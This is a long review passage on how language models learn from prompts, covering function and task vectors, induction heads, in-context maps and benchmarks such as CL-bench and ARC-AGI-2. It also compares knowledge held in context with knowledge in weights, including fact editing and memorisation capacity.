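Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found a similar vector and traced it to particular attention heads. For each head, they first averaged its output at the end of many prompts that demonstrated a task and that the model answered correctly. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and ran the model again with that one head's output replaced by its average. The head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

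$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Here $a$ is the head's output and $\bar{a}$ is the average. If the replacement raises the probability of "sad" as the opposite of "happy" from 0.05 to 0.15, the effect is 0.10.

Todd and colleagues averaged the effects over many tasks and kept the best heads, which were 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In GPT-J these heads attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. The sum of their average outputs on a task is its function vector. The researchers added this vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the network:

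| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with function vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks, and they count only questions that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

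The effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. They compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which calls up a procedure without containing it. This fits the retrieval account well. A vector for "country to capital" needn't contain "Paris", because the model already has that fact in its weights. Hendel and colleagues call the first half of the process a learning algorithm, but as in Todd's experiment, the models had almost certainly met the tasks in pretraining, so neither experiment shows whether the models learned the tasks from the examples or recognized them.

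Both groups tried to read their vectors by converting them directly into probabilities for the next token. For French to English in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, "English" was among the ten most probable tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the same method gave mostly letters and common words such as "in" and "the". Yet with the vector, the model translated 68% of the words correctly, compared with 14% for the query alone, so a model can use information that this method does not decode.

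### Which heads few-shot answers depend on

Inserting a vector shows that the vector can be enough to trigger a task. Researchers can test whether a model depends on the heads that produce the vector by disabling them, which is called ablation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, did this for function-vector heads and induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each head's output with its average over many tasks, which removes information about the current task. They identified the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others to avoid favouring those heads.

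The top 2% of heads of each kind barely overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. But function-vector heads usually scored higher on the test for induction than 90% of heads, so an experiment that disables "induction heads" can easily disable some heads that also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations, leaving the top heads of the other kind active. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

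This changes Olsson and colleagues' account, because they measured how much models benefit from earlier text in general, rather than few-shot accuracy. By their measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference was smaller in larger models. So induction heads help models use context, but few-shot answers in the larger models depend mainly on other heads.

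Induction heads may still be important during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads can't explain the early gains.

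### What a single vector leaves out

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it is nearly as accurate as the full prompt and more accurate than a prompt without demonstrations. Many two-step tasks fail this test. When Todd and colleagues asked GPT-J for the past tense of the last verb in a list, it scored 89% with ten demonstrations and 18% with a function vector. For the plural of the last noun, the scores were 90% and 28%.

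Sometimes they could build a better vector by adding simpler ones. For the capital of the last country in a list, they used

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

This swaps "first" for "last" and keeps "capital". The resulting vector scored 60%, compared with 15% for the vector taken from demonstrations of the combined task and 32% for the demonstrations themselves. The same method scored only 6% on translating the last word into French, so adding vectors doesn't work for every task.

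Even some one-step tasks need more than one fixed vector. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) used a script to write a constant task vector into the weights of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The vector scored between 85 and 90% on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, where 16 demonstrations scored 94 to 97%. It scored 48% on translating English to French, while demonstrations scored 87%. On doubling a number or adding seven, it scored under 1%, while demonstrations scored over 80%. One reason may be that French words and numbers often take several tokens, and a vector that produces the right first token may not suit the next. Hendel and colleagues had tested only one-token answers and named this as a limitation.

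A single vector is also poorly suited to storing many separate examples. A task vector in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 4,096 numbers however many demonstrations the prompt contains, and it is the same for every query. Yet Bertsch and colleagues' models relied on examples similar to the query, and GPT-2 could repeat a list of arbitrary nouns, which would be impossible with a vector that encoded only the instruction "repeat the list". Models must therefore keep information about individual examples as well as a summary of the task.

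The two may not be entirely separate. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced how information flows between examples in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The vectors for later examples contained information about the task and the kinds of input and output, drawn from earlier examples, especially the one just before. The model then combined information from the examples to make its prediction. This last step was largely sufficient for some tasks, but others also needed the links between examples. This helps explain why Bertsch and colleagues' model failed when each example could attend to only a few others. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, in which case the summary would be a blend of them.

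### Familiar words on a new map

Task vectors indicate what to do with a word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether a prompt can also change how a model represents the word itself. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, but never mentioned a grid. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

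Park and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each word in a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After about 1,400 words of context, the plot looked like the grid. To measure the match, they added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. This total reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

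The new structure didn't always replace the old one. When the examples arranged the days of the week in a circle in the wrong order, the two main directions in the model's activations still showed the normal week, and the new circle appeared in the next two. The model did learn to follow the new order, so a plot of only those two main directions would have missed what it had learned.

In a preliminary causal test, Park and colleagues shifted the current word's vector along the two main directions to another word's position. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. The map therefore has some effect on the model's predictions.

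*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Induction heads are enough to continue the walk, because any word that has already followed the current one is a valid next step. Disabling 32 induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. Induction heads matter much more here than in Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot tasks, probably because the answer usually appears in the walk right after an earlier copy of the current word.

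Disabling the induction heads left the grid in the plot intact, so the model can represent the grid and still predict badly. Disabling the previous-token heads destroyed the grid. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, so these heads mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors, and this alone produced a clear grid. The grid in the model could therefore be a by-product of copying. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

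In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the map plays a role. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same words, and the model represented both structures at once, in separate directions. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to a run on the ring moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors had almost no effect. Transplanting whole late-layer activations from one run to the other transferred the preference almost completely, but this is weaker evidence because a late activation already contains much of the source run's prediction. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with a representation of the structure.

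### Meanings that a model encodes but struggles to use

A model that had learned the map properly should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They call a representation inert in a given context if it has no causal effect on the model's response, even if a researcher can decode it.

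They first changed only where the walk appeared in the conversation. When it was at the start of the model's own answer, so that the next word followed immediately, the models reliably chose valid neighbours. When it was in the user's message and the model had to begin a reply, accuracy was much lower, although the map in the activations was about equally good. We would expect this drop if the models were mostly copying, because the last token before the reply was not a word from the walk that an induction head could look up.

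In a harder test, the walk was followed by up to ten examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below it. The models scored about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed each word with its coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The map was also less accurate in the activations for the rule's examples than in those for the walk, which suggests that the models didn't carry the map over to the new task.

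Reasoning models can also use a map by working it out in writing. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when given the coordinates. All these models are from 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but the results show that a clear map in a model's activations is poor evidence that the model can reason with it.

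### Letters without fixed meanings

In all these experiments, the words already had meanings that might help or get in the way. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this prior knowledge in *In-Context Algebra* by training a four-layer transformer on equations whose letters change meaning from sequence to sequence. Each letter represents an element of a group, which is a set with an operation that follows certain laws, like adding hours on a clock. A sequence might include $kb = i$ and $dc = c$, and the network has to complete $dp =$. Because $dc = c$, $d$ must act like zero in addition, so the answer is $p$.

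The network became almost perfect with enough equations in the context, even when it had seen neither the needed equation nor its reversed form. It did equally well on groups of eight elements that were absent from its training. Todd and colleagues then built sequences that a particular method could solve:

| Method | Accuracy with 50 equations |
|---|---|
| Copy the same equation from earlier | 100% |
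| Copy the reversed equation, using "ab" to answer "ba" | 98% |
| Recognise the element that acts like zero | 99% |
| Rule out answers already taken, as in a sudoku | 97% |
| Chain several equations together | 60% |

They also looked for the head that does the copying by taking each head's output from a sequence where copying was possible and inserting it into one where it wasn't. One head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. When they changed the answer in an earlier equation to a wrong one, this head promoted the wrong answer.

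The letters' meanings can't come from the weights, so the network must hold them in temporary memory. It can also combine several stored equations to get an answer that none of them contains. It learned how to do this in training, and its methods depend on the laws that groups obey. When the operations followed no such laws, its accuracy collapsed on equations it couldn't copy. As with the networks trained on regression, its success doesn't show that language models learn the same methods from ordinary text.

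## Can models learn unfamiliar tasks from a prompt? (2023–2026)

A small network trained only on equations has no other knowledge to fall back on, but a large language model has read much of the web. To show that such a model learned a task from its prompt, a test should meet three conditions:

- The task, or the facts it depends on, must be absent from pretraining.
- The questions must differ from the examples, so that copying an answer from the prompt is not enough.
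- The model must do badly on the same questions without the context.

A low score without the context is weak evidence by itself that a model learned the task from the prompt. GPT-3 translated Romanian poorly until it saw an example, although it already knew the language, and it may also have known how to unscramble words before it saw examples. Comparing scores with and without the context is convincing only if the material is new to the model, and outsiders can't search the pretraining text of most leading models to check. Researchers therefore look for material that is very unlikely to be in that text. Kossen and colleagues used their own private messages and concluded that models can learn truly novel tasks in context. Others have used a language with almost no presence on the web, strings of arbitrary symbols, and the laws of countries that don't exist.

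### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book, a test that uses Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. The model has to translate new sentences using a grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, when given the material, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

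The book explains the grammar and also contains more than 1,000 example sentences with translations, which are in effect demonstrations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the explanations from the examples to see which the model was using. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Google's model, on 100 sentences. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a correct one.

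| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A small selection of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Translation into Kalamang scored 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the better of the two full sets of examples, while translation into English scored 0.3 points lower. An 800-word prompt produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did. Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement comes from the translated sentences, and they found much the same for Nepali and Guarani.

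That claim is a little too strong. The explanations alone roughly doubled the score in both directions, though some of this may be vocabulary, since grammar books quote a lot of words. The whole book also gave a score 3.6 points higher than its example sentences alone for translation into Kalamang, unless the sentences came with glosses, which are a form of grammatical information. The model could make some use of grammar in a more convenient form. When it had to distinguish real Kalamang sentences from ones with the words in the wrong order, a list of the language's grammatical features (such as its word order) helped more than the book did.

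Aycock and colleagues also question the comparison with a human learner. The original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the person could learn from them while taking it. In Google's study, this person, who was not fluent, rated both sets of translations, including their own.

The Kalamang words had to come from the context, so the prompt clearly worked as a memory. The evidence that the model learned rules is weaker, because it seems to have relied more on the book's example translations than on its grammatical explanations. Bertsch and colleagues likewise found that models given long prompts mostly looked up similar examples.

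These results are for a small model from 2024, and the test may not be fair for newer ones. The grammar book is on the internet, so a later model's pretraining data could include it. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions from the benchmark to keep them from leaking into training data. Anyone who repeats the test on a current model should first check how well it translates Kalamang without the book.

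### A formal definition of learning

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes the question of the title literally and starts from a mathematical definition. In the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees some labelled examples and arrives at a function $f$ that labels new ones. In de Wynter's version, it has learned the task if

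$$\Pr\left[\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for test examples $E$ drawn from any distribution over the same kind of input. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for instance, the learner must get at most 10% wrong on at least 95% of test sets. Nothing in the definition requires the learner to change its weights. The demonstrations can be the training set, and $f$ can be the model with those demonstrations in its prompt. De Wynter therefore argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, and that how well it works is a matter for experiment.

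A model could satisfy this definition without learning the rule from the prompt, if it already knew the rule and only recognised it from the demonstrations. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) had already applied PAC theory to prompts, assuming that pretraining text is a mixture of tasks. They proved that a model can learn these tasks efficiently in context, but still concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

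De Wynter's version of PAC learning is also stricter than the standard one, which tests the learner on the same distribution that its examples came from.

### Nine tasks and 1.89 million predictions

The experiments used four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations. Programs generated the data, mostly from arbitrary symbols, so that knowledge of ordinary language would help little. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. A model that had learned the rule should score about 95%, and one that scored much higher had probably seen the answers before.

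| Task | Best model | Average across models, best prompt | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 93% | 89% | – |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 94% | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Check whether given moves join two parts of a path | 83% | 77% | – |
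| Check the result of adding and removing symbols | 92% | 73% | 72% |
| Check a route out of a maze | 70% | 63% | – |
| Check whether one string is another reversed | 77% | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 20% | 16% | – |

Guessing gives about 50% on every task except the last. The standard methods were decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The best language model outperformed them on four of the five tasks where they were compared, which is impressive because the standard methods had 2,000 training examples.

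Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. When the task was to join two parts of a path, accuracy with prompts that didn't describe the task rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with 100, the best result for any kind of prompt. The questions were yes-or-no, so a score of 9% mostly means that the model didn't answer in the required format, which counted as an error. Part of the rise therefore came from learning how to answer.

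De Wynter then changed one thing at a time:

- Replacing the description of the task with random words lowered accuracy a lot when there were few demonstrations, but made little difference when there were many.
- Shuffling the demonstrations had only a small effect.
- GPT-4o did as well or better, on average, when every demonstration had the negative label.

The result with random words suggests that, in long prompts, the examples mattered more than the instructions. The result with only negative labels is odd, because it is hard to infer a rule from examples that all have the same answer. Most of the prompts also described the task, and GPT-4o may already have known it. Counting zeros, reversing strings and checking paths are standard computer science exercises, so the rules were probably familiar even though the strings were new. De Wynter considers it unlikely that the models had trained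 on these tasks, partly because they did well on several different ones, but that would also happen if they knew several textbook exercises.

### When the test differs from the demonstrations

The main argument against robust learning comes from test sets that differ more and more from the demonstrations, such as mazes of a different size. Accuracy fell for every main type of prompt as the difference grew, and it fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out steps before it answers. The fitted slope was −1.4 for these prompts and −0.4 for demonstrations alone.

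These slopes appear, from the spread of the scores, to be in percentage points per step across five test sets. If so, accuracy fell from the first set to the last by about 6 points with chain-of-thought prompts, less than 2 with demonstrations alone, and about 11 for GPT-4o with chain of thought. De Wynter's word "brittle" is fair for the GPT-4o case but seems harsh for the others. But many of the averages started at or below 50%, and accuracy can't fall much when a model is already guessing.

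Scores also differed widely between similar tasks. Finding a pattern in a string and checking a route out of a maze can both be done by a very simple machine that reads its input once, but the average scores on them differed by 31 points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a weak form of learning that picks up statistical regularities in the prompt and often misses the rule behind them.

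The paper was last revised in February 2026, but the four models tested date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expects them to do better but still have trouble when the test differs from the demonstrations. The study is good evidence of how models of that generation answered in a single call, but weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

### New knowledge in long documents

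*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, does test reasoning models. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, created some by altering real facts and definitions, and drew the rest from obscure and very recent sources. As a control, Dou and colleagues ran a model without the contexts, and it solved less than 1% of the tasks.

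In one example, the context is a drone delivery company's software manual. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to use a command that isn't in the manual to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use that command, but its alternative left out the required airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and failed the task.

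The average task has 16.6 such criteria, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst, solving 11.8% on average, when they had to discover a law in experimental data or work inside a simulated environment. Applying written rules was easier, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks about laws and regulations.

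Dou and colleagues take these scores to mean that models are still poor at learning from context. All-or-nothing scoring makes them look worse than they are, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, went through the individual criteria and found that GPT-5.1, at a medium level of reasoning effort, met 76% of them while solving only 22.6% of the tasks. (If its failures were spread evenly and independently, 76% per criterion would mean solving about 1% of the tasks, so they must be concentrated in some tasks.)

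GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion in each of 281 tasks. About three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule about form or procedure, such as a prescribed label or the order of the steps, rather than a fact. Nearly all of these rules could be traced to the context, but fewer than a quarter could be guessed from the question.

Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 list the rules before answering. Its lists covered 94.4% of the rules that the graders would check. When the model also compared its draft with the list and repaired it, it solved 28.1% of the tasks. It did worse with lists from other tasks than with no list. The best of twelve other methods, several of which search the context for relevant passages, gained less than a point. So GPT-5.1 could find most of the rules when asked to, but often didn't apply them while answering the question. Wang and Sun saw a simpler version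 of this problem, in which models gave an outdated value even though the latest one was in the prompt. Overlooking rules can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5.1's failures, since it still failed more than 70% of the tasks with the lists.

Most of CL-bench also differs from few-shot learning, because the contexts usually state their rules and the model has to remember and apply them. Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge is new but the reasoning ability comes from the model. The tasks based on experimental data are the closest match, since the model has to infer the rule. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of them.

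On 24 May 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed a new top score of 27.9%, by GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. Much stronger models have come out since then, so current models may score higher.

### Puzzles that a few examples explain

ARC-AGI-2 is much closer to few-shot learning, and scores on it have risen very quickly. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to slide every shape down until it touches something. The second version, from March 2025, has rules with more steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a later version, puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second.

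OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By April 2026 The Aggregate Digest had GPT-5.5 at 85.0%.

The puzzles clearly meet two of the three conditions. The final grid is new, and a model can't know which rule to apply without the demonstrations. It is less clear whether the rules are unfamiliar. The puzzles deliberately use familiar concepts, such as objects and basic geometry, and a developer can train a model on any number of similar puzzles. Raventós and colleagues' network could fit new regression tasks after training on enough old ones, and models may have learned to solve new puzzles in a similar way, on a much larger scale.

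The models are probably combining operations they already had. But this is a much weaker claim than saying they only retrieve whole tasks from pretraining, because they have to get the particular combination from the demonstrations.

GPT-5.5 scored 85% on these puzzles within weeks of GPT-5.4 setting a record of 27.9% on CL-bench. One likely reason for the gap is that the solver can check its work on a puzzle. If a guessed rule doesn't turn the first grid of a demonstration into the second, the guess is wrong, and the solver can try again before answering. CL-bench has no such check, so a model that overlooks one requirement on page 12 gets no hint that anything is missing.

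### What long reasoning adds

Checking guesses takes many steps, so the ARC-AGI-2 scores are evidence about a whole system. The experiments on regression and task vectors tested what a network can get from demonstrations in a single forward pass, whereas a reasoning model may run thousands of passes before it answers, and each pass can use the text written so far.

Such a model can write down a possible rule ("the blue shapes move towards the red one"), try it on the first demonstration, find that it fails and write down another. Once the right rule is in the text, the model only has to apply it to produce the answer. The rule is still in temporary memory and disappears with the context, but it is stored as text that the model wrote. It need not have formed in the activations while the model was reading the demonstrations.

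Some systems for these puzzles do more than prompt a model with examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, report that the best score on the private test for the first version rose from 33% to 55.5% in a year. Two of the methods responsible were program synthesis, which searches for a computer program that reproduces the demonstrations, and test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights during the test and so isn't in-context learning. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that later systems commonly propose a solution, check it and refine it in a loop. This can be expensive. On the first version, o3 cost about \$4,500 per puzzle, though a year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under \$12 per puzzle.

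Testing the same model on the same puzzles with and without written reasoning could show how much of the learning happens in the forward pass. The closest comparison on CL-bench is between two levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high effort. Reasoning seems to matter less there than the puzzle results might suggest, but the model can still reason a little at low effort, so this comparison doesn't isolate a single forward pass either.

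## The same information in context and in weights: capacity, access and generalisation (2021–2026)

A company that wants a language model to follow its software manual can include the manual in every prompt, or it can fine-tune the model on the manual and leave it out of the prompt. With prompting, the model holds the manual's text in its key-value cache, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Several groups have tested both methods with identical material to compare what a model can do with it. To understand their results, we need some idea of how weights store facts.

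### How the weights hold facts

Feed-forward layers have about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that these layers do almost the same calculation as attention. Leaving out constants, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is a token's current vector, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The better $x$ matches a key $k_i$, the more of the value $v_i$ goes into the output. The keys and values come from the prompt in attention, but in a feed-forward layer they are weights, so they are the same for every prompt.

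Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

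A single pair usually doesn't determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every active pair.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers that recall a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

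1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, restore one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Meng and colleagues did this with 1,000 facts on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention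 later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

They then tried to change facts by editing one feed-forward matrix, $W$. Their method, ROME, takes the subject's activations as a key $k$, finds a value $v$ that makes the model give a new answer, and sets

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The edit uses the matrix $C$, which describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, to disturb other associations as little as possible. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the edit would be the delta rule from fast-weight networks, with a step large enough to remove the whole error. ROME's change is permanent, unlike an update to fast weights.

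The edits were false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows how often the model ranked the false answer above the true one for the edited subject, and how often it still ranked the true answer higher for similar subjects.

| | False answer, original wording | False answer, other wordings | True answer, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
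| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that successful edits don't confirm that facts were in the layers identified by tracing. They traced and edited 652 facts in GPT-J, and found almost no relation between the strength of the tracing result at a layer and how well an edit worked there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits worked well at nearly every layer they tried, even for facts that had been traced to other layers.

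According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), later studies found the same weak relation in other models, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing and editing success of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Tracing can also locate the same fact at different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

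Tracing may still be a fair guide to where recall happens in a given prompt. But an edit in one layer can override what another layer recalls, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact. A user can remove a fact from the context by deleting the sentence that states it, but a fact in the weights has no such clear location.

### How much each can hold

GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, and each of its 96 layers stores a key and a value of that total length for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

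$$96 \times 12{,}288 \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.7 \text{ MB per token}$$

The cache for a full window of 2,048 tokens therefore takes about 9.7 GB, less than 3% of the 350 GB needed for the 175 billion weights. For a million tokens, a cache of this design would need 4.7 TB, more than 13 times as much as the weights.

These figures show how much memory the hardware needs, which is very different from how much new information the cache holds. Software can rebuild the cache from the text and the weights, so the cache can't hold more new information than the text does. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, and a full window carries at most about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. The 9.7 GB consists of intermediate results that combine those 4 kilobytes with information from the weights.

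The weights also hold less than their size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences. Random data has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits were needed to encode the data with the model than without it. As the training set grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

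At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could memorise about 79 GB. This figure is rough, because Morris and colleagues averaged over models with at most 7 million parameters. It is still about 20 million times the 4 kilobytes in a full context window. Spread over GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, though, it comes to about 2 bits per token, far below the 15.6 bits that a token can carry. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise particular examples until they reach capacity. With more data, they memorise less of each example and learn more general patterns.

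Fine-tuning does not add capacity. As Chlon and Huang point out, a full fine-tune writes new material into the same bits that hold everything from pretraining. A cache, by contrast, starts empty for each context.

### What models lose in long contexts

Models get worse at using what is in the cache as the input grows. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks.

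Newer models do better, at least at finding information in long contexts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard test of long contexts, as largely saturated for frontier models. *LEAPS* (2026) used harder tests to evaluate 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Models with similar recall scores differed in how well they tracked a changing state and learned patterns from the context, and both abilities declined as the input grew. Learning patterns is the closest of these abilities to few-shot learning, so the decline matters for prompts with thousands of demonstrations. Length is only part of the difficulty. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on some tasks with 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply when the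 researchers made the tasks harder.

How much a model uses information in its context also depends on where the information appears. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context, even though the contexts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that a longer prompt can hurt a model's performance even when the model finds the relevant passage. When the researchers inserted text from unrelated essays between the evidence and the question, two small models sometimes failed problems that they could solve in the short version, even when they could retrieve all the evidence.

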